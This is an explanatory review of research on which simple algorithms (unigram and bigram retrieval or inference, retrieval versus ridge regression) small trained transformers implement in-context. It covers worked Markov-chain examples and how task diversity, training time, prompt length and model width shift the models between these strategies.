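# Which simple algorithms trained sequence models implement, and how in-context strategies compete

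## What does it mean to say that a trained model runs an algorithm?

A sequence model is a program that takes a string of symbols and returns a probability for each symbol that could come next. Large language models are sequence models whose symbols are words and pieces of words. Almost all of them use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Some researchers train very small transformers on artificial strings whose statistics they choose. The outputs of these models often agree almost perfectly with those of a short recipe, such as "count the symbols in the prompt and predict in proportion" or "work out which known source produced the prompt and predict as that source would".

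The statement that a trained model runs an algorithm can stand for several claims, some much harder to establish than others. Telling them apart requires a little background on the models, the data and the arithmetic.

### Inside a two-layer transformer

A model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training feeds it sequences and adjusts the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the symbol that came next. Training does this by minimising the loss, which is the average of −log p(next symbol | symbols so far) over all positions. The loss at one position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct symbol probability 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two networks that compute the same probabilities in different ways have the same loss.

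The network that Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, took apart is typical of the field. It handles V = 10 symbols. A lookup table turns each symbol into a vector of 64 numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each position of the sequence. Every later block reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

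final stream = embedding + attention 1 + feed-forward 1 + attention 2 + feed-forward 2

A final linear step converts the total into ten scores, and exponentiating and normalising those gives ten probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing itself. Because blocks add to the stream, a researcher can remove or replace one block's contribution, rerun the rest of the network and see what changes.

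Attention blocks move information between positions. For each position, the block compares a query vector with the keys from that position and every earlier one. It weights each position's value by how well the key matches the query and by the distance between the two positions, then returns the weighted average. If all the weights are equal, the average amounts to a histogram of the prompt so far. If all the weight falls on the previous position, the block copies the previous symbol into the current position.

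Feed-forward blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) work on one position at a time. They expand the 64 numbers at that position to 256, apply a nonlinear function to each, and compress the result back to 64. This lets them combine the information that attention has gathered there. Their weights can also store information about the training data.

Gibson and colleagues chose a two-layer model, which they describe as the simplest architecture known to show the full range of behaviour they wanted to study.

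### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning happens after training, when the weights no longer change but the model's predictions still adapt to whatever regularity the prompt contains. Gibson and colleagues contrast this with a network trained on data from a single dynamical system, which typically predicts worse on data from another system. A transformer trained on varied enough data can often infer a new system's rule from the prompt.

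Most work on this question uses one controlled design, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes in general form. The experimenter draws D tasks from a prior (a probability distribution over possible tasks) and fixes them. Training picks tasks at random from this list and generates sequences from them. After n training steps, the experimenter tests the model on new sequences from the D training tasks (in-distribution) and on sequences from newly drawn tasks (out-of-distribution).

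In the simplest case, each task is an urn with its own fixed mix of coloured balls, a sequence is a series of draws with replacement, and the model has to predict the next colour. In the linear regression version, each task is a hidden vector **w**, and the prompt lists inputs **x** with noisy values of **w**·**x**. The classification version differs slightly because each task is a single labelled item and one prompt mixes several tasks.

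Two terms in this literature are easy to misread. "Memorizing" refers to the training tasks and hardly ever to individual sequences. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) generated new sequences at every training step, so a sequence was unlikely to repeat. "Out-of-distribution" tasks are new, but they are drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and their sequences are generated by the same rules.

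The two kinds of test distinguish two families of strategy. A retrieval strategy identifies which training task produced the prompt and predicts with the stored task, so it does well on the D training tasks and badly on others. An inference strategy estimates the task from the prompt alone, so its predictions don't depend on whether the task appeared in training.

### Markov chains, Bayes' rule and KL divergence

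Many of these experiments use Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. For example, a chain called Sticky has two symbols, A and B. After an A, the next symbol is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After a B, each symbol has probability 0.5. The transition matrix is the table of these probabilities, with one row for each current symbol: (0.9, 0.1) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B.

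In a long run of Sticky, about five sixths of the symbols are A. This long-run share is the stationary distribution, and one more step leaves it unchanged: 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6. A second chain, Coin, has both rows equal to (0.5, 0.5), so its stationary distribution is half and half. The real experiments by Park and colleagues are only modestly larger, with ten symbols, sequences of length L = 512, and between 4 and 2,048 randomly drawn chains.

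Now suppose that the training set contains only Sticky and Coin, so D = 2, and that the prompt is A A A A. Bayes' rule weights each chain by its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. If we ignore the first symbol, Sticky gives the three A-to-A steps probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and Coin gives them 0.5³ = 0.125. With equal priors, the posterior probability that Sticky produced the prompt is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85. The retrieval prediction averages the two chains' predictions with these weights, so the probability of another A is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

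An inference strategy ignores both stored chains and instead counts transitions in the sequence. A followed A three times out of three. Adding one imaginary count for each symbol, to avoid certainty after so little data, gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80. This also applies Bayes' rule, with a prior under which every possible row of probabilities is equally likely. Park and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both stress that the two strategies differ in whether the prior covers a finite list of known tasks or a continuous range of possible tasks.

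So the two procedures give 0.84 and 0.80. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on the gap between two distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Here, with the retrieval prediction as P, it is about 0.006, so it would be hard to tell from this prompt alone which procedure a model's outputs resembled. The prompt B B B B is far more informative. Under both Sticky and Coin, B follows B half the time, so retrieval predicts 0.5 however long the run of Bs becomes. Counting again gives 0.80. The divergence is now 0.22, almost forty times larger. The test on new tasks matters so much because the strategies make clearly different predictions on prompts that no training task explains well.

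KL divergence is not symmetric, and the papers do not all compute it the same way. Park and colleagues measure from the model's transition matrix to the true one, Gibson and colleagues measure from a candidate formula to the model, and Wurgaft and colleagues use a symmetrised version in their urn experiments, so raw values from different papers are not comparable.

Training minimizes the average loss, which equals an unavoidable amount due to randomness plus the KL divergence from the true next-symbol probabilities, given the prompt, to the model's. On the training mixture, the true probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule gives over the D stored tasks, so no predictor can do better there than ideal retrieval. This makes it puzzling that trained models ever settle on counting, and Wurgaft and colleagues start from this puzzle.

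### Matching, representing and using

Suppose a model trained on Sticky and Coin returns 0.84 after A A A A, and agrees with the retrieval formula on that prompt and thousands of others. This is evidence that the model's outputs match the algorithm's. Park and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to identify what they call algorithmic phases, the ranges of training and test settings in which one of four formulas best describes the outputs. Each formula performs either retrieval or inference, using counts of either single symbols or adjacent pairs. Evidence from outputs can be very strong. Wurgaft and colleagues predict their models' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without looking at the weights.

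But different procedures can compute the same formula for a model's outputs. One program could keep a running tally of symbol pairs while another rescans the whole prompt at every step, and both would print the same probabilities. The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applies to trained networks, distinguish what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. Matching a model's outputs is mostly evidence about what problem it solves.

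A stronger claim is that the model represents the algorithm's intermediate quantities. For retrieval, the obvious one is the posterior, which is 0.85 in the example. If a simple readout trained on the model's activations can recover that number across many prompts, the activations contain it. But a readout can also succeed because the input already makes a quantity easy to read. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an example with numbers written in base 8, where the remainder on division by 2, 4 or 8 depends only on the last digit. Any representation that keeps the digits in place makes those remainders readable, without any contribution from training.

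When most people say that a model runs an algorithm, they mean that it uses those quantities to produce its outputs. Testing this requires an intervention. If the model uses the retrieval algorithm, overwriting the internal 0.85 with 0.10 should lower the probability of another A from 0.84 to 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.54. If the output stays at 0.84, the number was present but the model didn't use it to produce the output.

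In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) show how far these claims can diverge. They trained ten-layer transformers to report a chosen digit of a number rewritten in another base. The textbook method raises the base to the power of the digit's position, divides the number by the result, drops the fraction and takes a remainder. The models answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, and a linear readout recovered the quotient from the activations at the digit-position symbol with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

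Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that location with what they would have read in a different prompt. When the other prompt differed only in the number, or only in the base, no answers changed. When it differed only in the digit position, 99.84% of answers switched to the other prompt's answer. A quotient depends on all three inputs, so the outputs cannot have been relying on a quotient read from that location. Darade and Thorat note that they did not analyze the final stage of the computation, where some kind of arithmetic may still happen.

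Philosophers have argued for decades about when a physical system implements an algorithm. Early accounts required only a mapping that carries the system's states onto the algorithm's states in the right order, but objections convinced many that this was far too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require the mapping to hold under interventions. Changing the system and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

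A claim that a model uses an algorithm's quantities has to state how simply the network encodes them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, got a perfect score for such a match.

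This is why researchers favor small settings, such as two-layer models trained on sequences of ten symbols. For a mixture of D Markov chains, the posterior, the counts and the resulting predictions can be computed exactly for every prompt, so a researcher can check outputs, activations and the effects of interventions against them. Nobody can compute the correct probability of the next word in a newspaper, and Darade and Thorat point out that in natural language and vision, the relations a model has to work out are rarely specified precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm.

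Small models also take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times. Gibson and colleagues varied D from 8 to 1,024, ran a million training steps at each setting and saved copies of the model along the way. The drawback is that small models differ from the systems people use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues studied small models despite this, hoping to find simple patterns that carry over to larger ones.

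## Which simple algorithms describe models trained on Markov chains?

In Markov chain experiments presented at ICLR 2025, Park and colleagues compared their models' outputs with four formulas, two for inference and two for retrieval. All four are simple enough to work out by hand for a prompt of five symbols.

### The training setup

Park and colleagues train models on D fixed Markov chains with V = 10 symbols, where D is a power of two from 4 to 2,048. They draw each row of each transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. They set all its parameters to 1, so every possible row is equally likely. The rows are quite uneven. The average entry is 0.1, but the largest of the ten averages about 0.29.

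Each training sequence has 512 symbols, the first drawn from the chain's stationary distribution. The probabilities of selecting each chain are also random, so some chains come up more often than others, but Park and colleagues saw no interesting effects from this. The two-layer transformer represents each position with 64 numbers and trains on 128 sequences at each of 107,978 steps, or about seven billion symbols in total.

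The model's output on a single prompt gives only one row of its inferred transition matrix, the row for the prompt's last symbol. Park and colleagues therefore give the model ten prompts from the same test chain, each 400 symbols long and ending in a different symbol, and stack the outputs into a full estimated matrix. They compare this matrix with the true one by KL divergence, giving more weight to the rows of common symbols, and average the results over 30 chains.

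### Four ways to predict the next symbol

Consider a smaller version with two symbols and two training chains, which are equally likely to have produced the prompt.

| | Probability of A after A | Probability of A after B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Chain 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/3 |

The prompt is A A B A A, and the task is to give the probability that the next symbol is A.

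Unigram inference predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has appeared so far:

P(next = j) = N(j) / t

Here N(j) is the number of times symbol j occurs among the t symbols of the prompt. Four of the five symbols are A, so the prediction is 4/5 = 0.80. The formula doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, including which one came last.

Bigram inference looks only at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, i:

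P(next = j) = (N(i→j) + 1) / (N(i→any) + V)

The prompt contains four transitions: A→A, A→B, B→A and A→A. Three start from A, and two of those lead to A, so the predicted probability that A comes next is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.60. The final A doesn't count as a starting point because nothing has followed it yet.

The retrieval formulas give each training chain d a posterior probability and average the chains' own predictions:

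P(next = j) = Σ_d P(chain d | prompt) × T_d(i→j)

T_d(i→j) is the probability that chain d moves from state i to state j. Unigram and bigram retrieval both compute the posterior from each chain's likelihood, which is the probability the chain gives to the prompt. They differ only in how they compute that likelihood.

For each chain, unigram retrieval multiplies the long-run shares of the symbols in the prompt, as if each symbol were an independent draw. Chain 1 gets (2/3)⁴ × 1/3 = 16/243, and chain 2 gets (1/3)⁴ × 2/3 = 2/243. With equal priors, the posterior probability of chain 1 is 16/18, or about 0.89. The prediction is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

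Bigram retrieval multiplies the transition probabilities instead. If we ignore the first symbol, chain 1 gives the four transitions probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0512, and chain 2 gives them 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0128. The posterior probability of chain 1 is 0.0512 / (0.0512 + 0.0128) = 0.80, and the prediction is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Unigram retrieval identifies the chain from symbol frequencies alone, but then predicts with that chain's full transition row, so its prediction depends on the current symbol. Park and colleagues also tried two variants that identify the chain in the same two ways and then predict from its long-run shares. These would give 0.63 and 0.60 here. Park and colleagues dropped both variants because neither helped much to explain the models' outputs.

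Gibson and colleagues use the same four algorithms with slightly different conventions. Their bigram likelihood includes the stationary probability of the first symbol, and their unigram inference adds one to each symbol's count. With these conventions, bigram retrieval would give 0.73 instead of 0.68 on this prompt, and unigram inference would give 0.71 instead of 0.80. These differences are big only because the prompt is so short, and they hardly matter over hundreds of symbols.

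### Discrete and continuous priors

Gibson and colleagues derive all four algorithms from a single expression:

P(next = j | prompt) = ∫ T(i→j) P(T | prompt) dT

The prediction averages over every transition matrix T that could have produced the prompt, weighting each by its posterior probability. This leaves open which prior to put on T and whether to compute the likelihood from single symbols or from pairs.

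With a discrete prior on the D training matrices, the integral becomes a sum of D terms, giving a retrieval formula. A continuous prior over all possible matrices gives an inference formula.

For the flat prior in Park and colleagues' setup, the integral has an exact solution, which is the add-one rule. The example shows why. Let p be the unknown probability of A after A, and treat all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The three transitions that start from A (two to A and one to B) have probability p²(1 − p). The average of p, weighted by this likelihood, is

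∫ p³(1 − p) dp / ∫ p²(1 − p) dp = (1/20) / (1/12) = 0.60

Bigram inference gave this same answer, so the imaginary counts come from the prior, and a different prior changes them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, under a Dirichlet prior with parameter α for each symbol, the best prediction adds α to each count. An α below 1 favours rows in which a few transitions take most of the probability. With α = 0.1, the example gives 2.1 / 3.2, or about 0.66.

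The exact treatment doesn't carry over to unigram inference. The right prior there would be the distribution of long-run symbol shares across random chains, but its form is unknown, so Gibson and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution instead. A more basic problem with both unigram algorithms is that they ignore the order of the symbols. Gibson and colleagues show that with long prompts, bigram inference does at least as well as unigram inference on average, and strictly better unless the next symbol is independent of the current one. The list of algorithms stops at bigrams because, as they also show, looking back two symbols would bring no further gain, since only the current symbol in a Markov chain affects the next.

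The choice between a discrete and a continuous prior also arises outside Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues define their two predictors the same way in every setting they study. In linear regression, the discrete prior leads to a weighted average of the stored vectors, and the continuous prior leads to ridge regression, which fits a vector to the examples while keeping its entries small. In their urn experiments, the order of the balls carries no information, so there is no distinction between unigrams and bigrams, and only two algorithms remain.

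Other groups have also compared trained models with the bigram inference formula. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) drew a new random chain for every training sequence, so there was no fixed list of chains to retrieve. One-layer transformers failed to match the add-constant rule. Two-layer transformers matched it, but less closely than Mamba, a design without attention, which needed only one layer. D'Angelo and colleagues studied more general chains, in which the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, and found that transformers match the rule when every prompt begins with a special start token.

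Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, used chains with 30 symbols and α = 0.1. With enough training chains and a wide enough network, their models estimated the transition probabilities of new chains from the prompt. But when the test chains came from priors with a much larger α, the error of their standard models grew, while the error of the counting formula stayed roughly constant. This suggests that what those models learned depends more on the training prior than the formula does. So there is good evidence from several groups that bigram inference describes how models behave on chains like those in training, but less evidence that it describes how they behave on all chains.

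### Shuffling the prompt

The four predictions in the example (0.80, 0.60, 0.73 and 0.68) all differ, so a model's output can be compared with each to see which is closest. Park and colleagues make this comparison, but they first run two tests that don't require exact formulas. One tests whether the model uses the order of the symbols, and the other whether it relies on the training chains.

To test for order, they shuffle the prompt, which keeps the symbol counts but destroys the information in the transitions. For example, shuffling might turn A A B A A into B A A A A. The current symbol is still A, and there are still four As and one B, but every transition from A now leads to A.

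| Algorithm | A A B A A | B A A A A |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Bigram inference | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Only the bigram predictions move. Park and colleagues measure how much worse the model's estimated matrix becomes after the shuffle:

bigram use = [KL(shuffled estimate‖truth) − KL(original estimate‖truth)] / KL(long-run shares‖truth)

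They average this over prompts from training chains and clip it to between 0 and 1. The denominator is the error of a predictor that uses the chain's exact long-run shares and ignores its transitions. In a long shuffled prompt, every symbol is followed by a near-random sample of the others, so bigram inference predicts roughly the long-run shares and scores close to 1, while a unigram algorithm scores close to 0.

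### Testing for a pull towards the training chains

To test for retrieval, Park and colleagues use prompts from a new chain. They also draw a fresh random set of matrices, equal in number to the training set, that the model has never encountered. Then they check whether the model's estimated matrix lies closer to the nearest training matrix or to the nearest fresh one:

proximity = 1 − (KL distance to nearest training matrix) / (KL distance to nearest fresh matrix)

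They again average the result and limit it to between 0 and 1. A model that doesn't use the training chains should be about equally close to both sets, so it scores about 0. If a model's output matches a training chain exactly, the numerator is zero and the score is 1. The two sets must be the same size because a larger set would be more likely to contain a close match by chance.

The prompts have to come from a new chain because accurate counting on a training chain would also produce a matrix close to a training matrix. In the two-symbol example, suppose the new chain moves from A to A with probability 0.7 and from B to A with probability 0.4. After a long prompt that ends in A, bigram inference predicts another A with probability close to 0.70, and unigram inference gives 0.57, the new chain's long-run share of A. Both retrieval algorithms settle on chain 1, which fits the prompt better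 than chain 2, and predict A with probability 0.80.

The error looks mild here, but it's much more serious with ten symbols. Park and colleagues found that retrieval gets worse on new chains as the prompt grows, even though a longer prompt identifies the closest training chain more reliably. In high-dimensional spaces, randomly drawn points tend to be far from one another, and even the nearest training matrix is typically a worse guess at a new matrix than the average of all the training matrices. Retrieval stays near that average when the prompt is short because it spreads its weight across many chains, but a long prompt concentrates the weight on a single wrong chain.

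Together, the two scores split the range of training settings into four regions, one for each algorithm. Park and colleagues then compared the models' outputs with the four formulas directly. In each region, the KL divergence was small for the formula the tests picked out, and computing it in the other direction made little difference.

They also tested models from different stages of training on a prompt that random chains would almost never produce, the repeated pattern 0 1 2. When a model was mostly doing unigram inference, its prediction didn't depend on the last symbol. In the bigram inference stage, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. With more training, bigram retrieval became dominant, and the model continued the prompt using the training chain with the most similar transitions. Its accuracy fell to one third. This result is useful because the three stages produce visibly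 different sequences, so telling them apart doesn't depend on small numerical differences.

### Blending the four formulas

Many models fall between the four formulas, especially when one algorithm is replacing another during training. To describe these cases, Park and colleagues fit a blend, which they call linear interpolation of algorithms. They look for four mixing weights w that minimise

average of [p_model − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄)]²

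subject to every w being at least zero and all four adding up to one. Here p_model is the model's list of next-symbol probabilities for a prompt, and p₁ to p₄ are the lists that the four formulas give for the same prompt. The sum condition keeps the blend a valid set of probabilities. The other condition stops the formulas from cancelling each other out, as they could if one had a large positive weight and another a large negative one. Park and colleagues chose squared error over KL divergence because it avoids some numerical trouble and gave similar results whenever the fit was good.

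One prompt isn't enough to determine the weights. Suppose a model gives 0.64 after A A B A A. That could be an equal blend of bigram inference (0.60) and bigram retrieval (0.68), or it could be 80% bigram inference and 20% unigram inference (0.80). The prompt A B A B A separates the two explanations, because bigram inference gives 0.25, bigram retrieval about 0.24 and unigram inference 0.60, so the first blend predicts 0.24 and the second 0.32. Park and colleagues use prompts from 300 chains sampled independently from the training set, and repeat the fit for each value of D and each saved copy of the model.

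The fit is very close, with a remaining error of around 0.001 in most settings and around 0.005 where one algorithm replaces another. Park and colleagues describe this error as the quantity that the fit minimises, which is a squared distance. A squared distance of 0.001, summed over ten symbols, corresponds to a typical error of 0.01 in each probability.

Whether this error is small depends on how far apart the formulas are. A randomly drawn row has an average squared distance of about 0.08 from the uniform distribution, so an error of 0.001 is tiny by comparison. Bigram inference and bigram retrieval are much closer to each other on training chains. In a prompt of 400 symbols, the current symbol appears about 40 times, and the add-one rule then misses the true row by an average squared distance of about 0.016. Bigram retrieval has almost certainly found the right chain by that point, so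 0.016 is also roughly the gap between the two formulas. An error of 0.001 is still small relative to that gap, but 0.005 is nearly a third of it, so the blend describes models in transition less closely than the raw errors alone would make it seem. The KL divergence between the blend and the model follows the same pattern, with values near zero inside each region and slightly higher at the edges.

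A flexible enough blend of predictors might fit anything, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with four arbitrary ones: a fixed random transition matrix, a fixed random distribution, a rule that gives probability 0.2 to every even-numbered symbol, and a rule that always predicts symbol 0. Fitted alone, these predictors had nearly constant weights throughout training, and no phases appeared. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight, and the original four kept their earlier pattern. This rules out the worry that the procedure finds phases in any data, but a fifth sensible predictor might fit equally well.

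The mixture weights describe only the model's outputs, and outputs that fit a mixture of two formulas do not necessarily come from two separate circuits. D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a single two-layer attention circuit can combine exact and partial matches to the current context. For ordinary Markov chains, this means blending pair counts with symbol counts.

Mixing weights from the training chains also predict fairly accurately how well a model will do on new chains, though the models always do slightly better than the blend. Park and colleagues suspect that the models change their blend from prompt to prompt, which a fixed set of weights can't capture, and that bigram retrieval contributes more when the prompt resembles a training chain.

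## Which training and test conditions favour each algorithm?

### Task diversity

The effect of task diversity first became clear in linear regression. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained eight-layer transformers on prompts of up to 16 examples. Each example paired an input **x** of eight numbers with its noisy target y. The D hidden vectors **w** came from a Gaussian prior.

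They compared the models with two estimators. The retrieval estimator is the best possible one for the training list:

**ŵ** = Σ_d p_d **w**_d, with p_d proportional to exp(−Σ_i (y_i − **w**_d·**x**_i)² / 2σ²)

Stored vectors that fit the examples well get more weight. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. Ridge regression is the best estimator for new vectors from the prior:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

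X holds the inputs, one per row, **y** holds the targets and I is the identity matrix.

A one-dimensional case shows how retrieval and ridge regression differ. Suppose the stored values of w are 0 and 1, and every example in the prompt is x = 1, y = 0.6. After one example, retrieval estimates w as 0.60 and ridge regression as 0.48. After ten examples, retrieval estimates 0.98, close to the nearest stored value, while ridge regression estimates 0.59.

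With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' errors closely tracked those of retrieval, so the models did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, their errors moved gradually towards those of ridge regression. Compared with retrieval, they then did much better on new tasks but had a higher training loss.

Raventós and colleagues found a sharper threshold by varying the amount of training for each number of tasks, D. With few tasks, training on more sequences moved the models towards retrieval. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though the list of tasks stayed the same. A smaller, four-layer model had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training didn't change it.

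Raventós and colleagues tested whether the models were still doing retrieval, but with a blurred memory of too many vectors. They replaced each stored vector in the retrieval formula with a Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still beat this estimator, which suggests that they were not doing blurred retrieval. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time the dimension of the problem doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of stored vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

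Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with Markov chains. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains increased, then dropped abruptly at 64 chains. Beyond that, the models predicted new chains almost as well as training chains.

The two thresholds measure different things, so their values can't be compared directly. The threshold of 64 was measured at one early point in training, and Park and colleagues note that it can rise with further training. The regression threshold is the task diversity above which further training no longer favours retrieval. Below it, the regression models also came close to ridge regression and then moved away. For up to about 1,000 tasks, the training step at which the small model came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as D^0.47, so more diverse training kept models near ridge regression for longer.

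Gibson and colleagues found that Markov chain models have both kinds of boundary. In their experiments, bigram inference appeared only above about 94 chains. Extrapolation suggests that it should last indefinitely only above about 7,000 chains, though a different method of extrapolating gave about 5,000. This second boundary is the closer analogue of the regression threshold.

### Training time

Park and colleagues' phase map has task diversity on one axis and training steps on the other. A single training run moves across it at a fixed D, and their fitted blends give these sequences of dominant algorithms:

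| Training chains | Early | Later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram inference | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| 64 | Unigram inference | Bigram inference | Bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | Unigram inference | Bigram inference | Bigram inference |

With 4 training chains, the model never goes through a stage of bigram inference. Its error on those chains falls throughout training, while its error on new chains rises as it comes to rely on the stored matrices.

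Park and colleagues saw transience mostly when they trained models on between 32 and 1,024 chains. With 128 chains, the errors on training chains and new chains both drop sharply at around step 600, when the model begins to use transitions. After that, the error on training chains continues to fall slowly, but the error on new chains rises again. With 64 chains, bigram retrieval starts to displace bigram inference after about 1,000 steps. Park and colleagues attribute this pattern to bigram retrieval having a lower training loss but taking longer to learn. The training loss alone would not reveal the change, because it improves smoothly while the model loses its ability to handle new chains.

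With 2,048 chains, bigram inference lasted until training ended, and bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear. Training may just have ended too soon. If Gibson and colleagues' upper boundary applies to this setup, a model trained on 2,048 chains would eventually switch to retrieval as well.

D hardly affects when bigram inference appears, provided that there are enough chains for it to appear at all. The usefulness of symbol counts (unigram statistics) seems to matter more. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that loss fell early in training, stayed level for a long time, then fell again to nearly that of the best bigram predictor. Transformers learned much faster when symbol counts did not help them predict the training chains. This suggests that an easy partial solution can delay learning of the better one.

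Results partly disagree about the first few hundred steps. Park and colleagues tested for a pull towards the training chains and classed models of middling diversity as starting with retrieval, although their fitted blend for 64 chains starts with unigram inference. Gibson and colleagues found that early outputs were closest to unigram inference at essentially every diversity. They also point out that with many chains, unigram inference and unigram retrieval both give fairly uniform predictions, so a model's outputs can resemble both. The labels for these early steps are therefore less certain than those for the later bigram phases.

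### Prompt length

Retrieval needs far fewer symbols than counting, provided the prompt comes from a training chain. Picking one of D equally likely chains takes log D nats of information (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), which is 4.2 for 64 chains and 7.6 for 2,048. With ten symbols and the flat prior, a row of a transition matrix has an average entropy of about 1.93 nats, against 2.30 for a uniform row. A transition therefore gives roughly 0.37 nats about which chain is running, so about 11 transitions could identify one of 64 chains, and about 20 could identify one of 2,048.

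After 20 transitions, each symbol has appeared only about twice. The average KL divergence of bigram inference from the true row is about 0.32, barely better than the 0.37 of a uniform guess, but it falls to about 0.08 after 400 symbols. A longer prompt therefore steadily reduces the advantage of retrieval on training chains. On new chains, bigram inference keeps improving as the prompt grows, while retrieval settles more firmly on a wrong chain.

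Park and colleagues measured these effects by testing each saved model on prompts of different lengths. On training chains, longer prompts always helped. On new chains, the results depended on D and on the stage of training. For a model trained on 16 chains and tested at step 26,357, the error on new chains first rose with prompt length and then fell. Park and colleagues attribute the rise to bigram retrieval, which picks an unsuitable chain from a short prompt, and the fall to the model shifting to unigram inference as the prompt gets longer. An ideal retrieval predictor would never shift in this way, because it assigns zero probability to chains outside the training set.

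Shuffling the prompts produced another reversal. Extra context reduced the error at first, because unigram retrieval can identify a suitable chain from symbol counts even when the order is scrambled. With still more context, bigram inference took over and relied on the false transitions that shuffling had created. The error then stopped falling and rose slightly.

These results show that the phase map depends on prompt length. Park and colleagues drew it using prompts of 400 symbols, and the same trained network can fall into a different phase when the prompt is shorter.

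### Model size, number of states and tokens

Park and colleagues also redrew the map for a model four times as wide, with 256 numbers per position instead of 64. Bigram inference appeared only with 1,024 or more training chains, sixteen times as many as the narrower model needed. They argue that the wider model can carry out bigram inference but learns the retrieval algorithms relatively faster because it has more parameters in which to store matrices.

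This comparison holds total computation constant. A wider model uses more computation per step, so it trained for far fewer steps. When Park and colleagues compared models after the same 10,000 steps, they found nearly the opposite: larger models did better on new chains, which they attributed to larger models learning more per step. The claim that width favours retrieval therefore depends on whether computation or steps are held fixed, although the regression experiments offer some independent support. Raventós and colleagues kept the number of steps the same in those experiments, and making their small model wider or deeper still raised its threshold, but making their larger model wider had no effect.

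Lepage and colleagues instead reported a minimum size, below which their transformers memorized training patterns rather than estimating transitions. Both findings could be right if a network needs a certain capacity to count transitions among 30 symbols, and extra capacity mainly makes it easier to store chains.

The feed-forward blocks seem to matter most for storage. Park and colleagues made these blocks shrink the vector at each position to a quarter of its size, instead of expanding it fourfold. Both retrieval algorithms then became much weaker, and bigram inference appeared when the model was trained on only 32 chains. With a sixteenfold expansion, the model trained on 64 chains never showed bigram inference. Using one attention head or sixteen made little difference.

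Position encoding had a larger effect. The standard model used rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between positions. When Park and colleagues replaced these with a learned vector for each position, unigram retrieval lasted longer and bigram inference needed 256 chains instead of 64. In regression, stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the diversity threshold but made predictions worse.

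With only two symbols instead of ten, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Park and colleagues explain that such chains are easy to store. A two-symbol chain has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-symbol chain. Losing bigram inference should also reduce accuracy much less with two symbols. If we plot each two-symbol chain as a point in a unit square, a new chain lies about 0.01 on average from the nearest of 2,048 random training chains. Counting over 400 symbols usually gives a larger error than that, so retrieval from such a dense list would predict new chains about as well as inference does. The two families of strategy give clearly different predictions only when the training chains are sparse.

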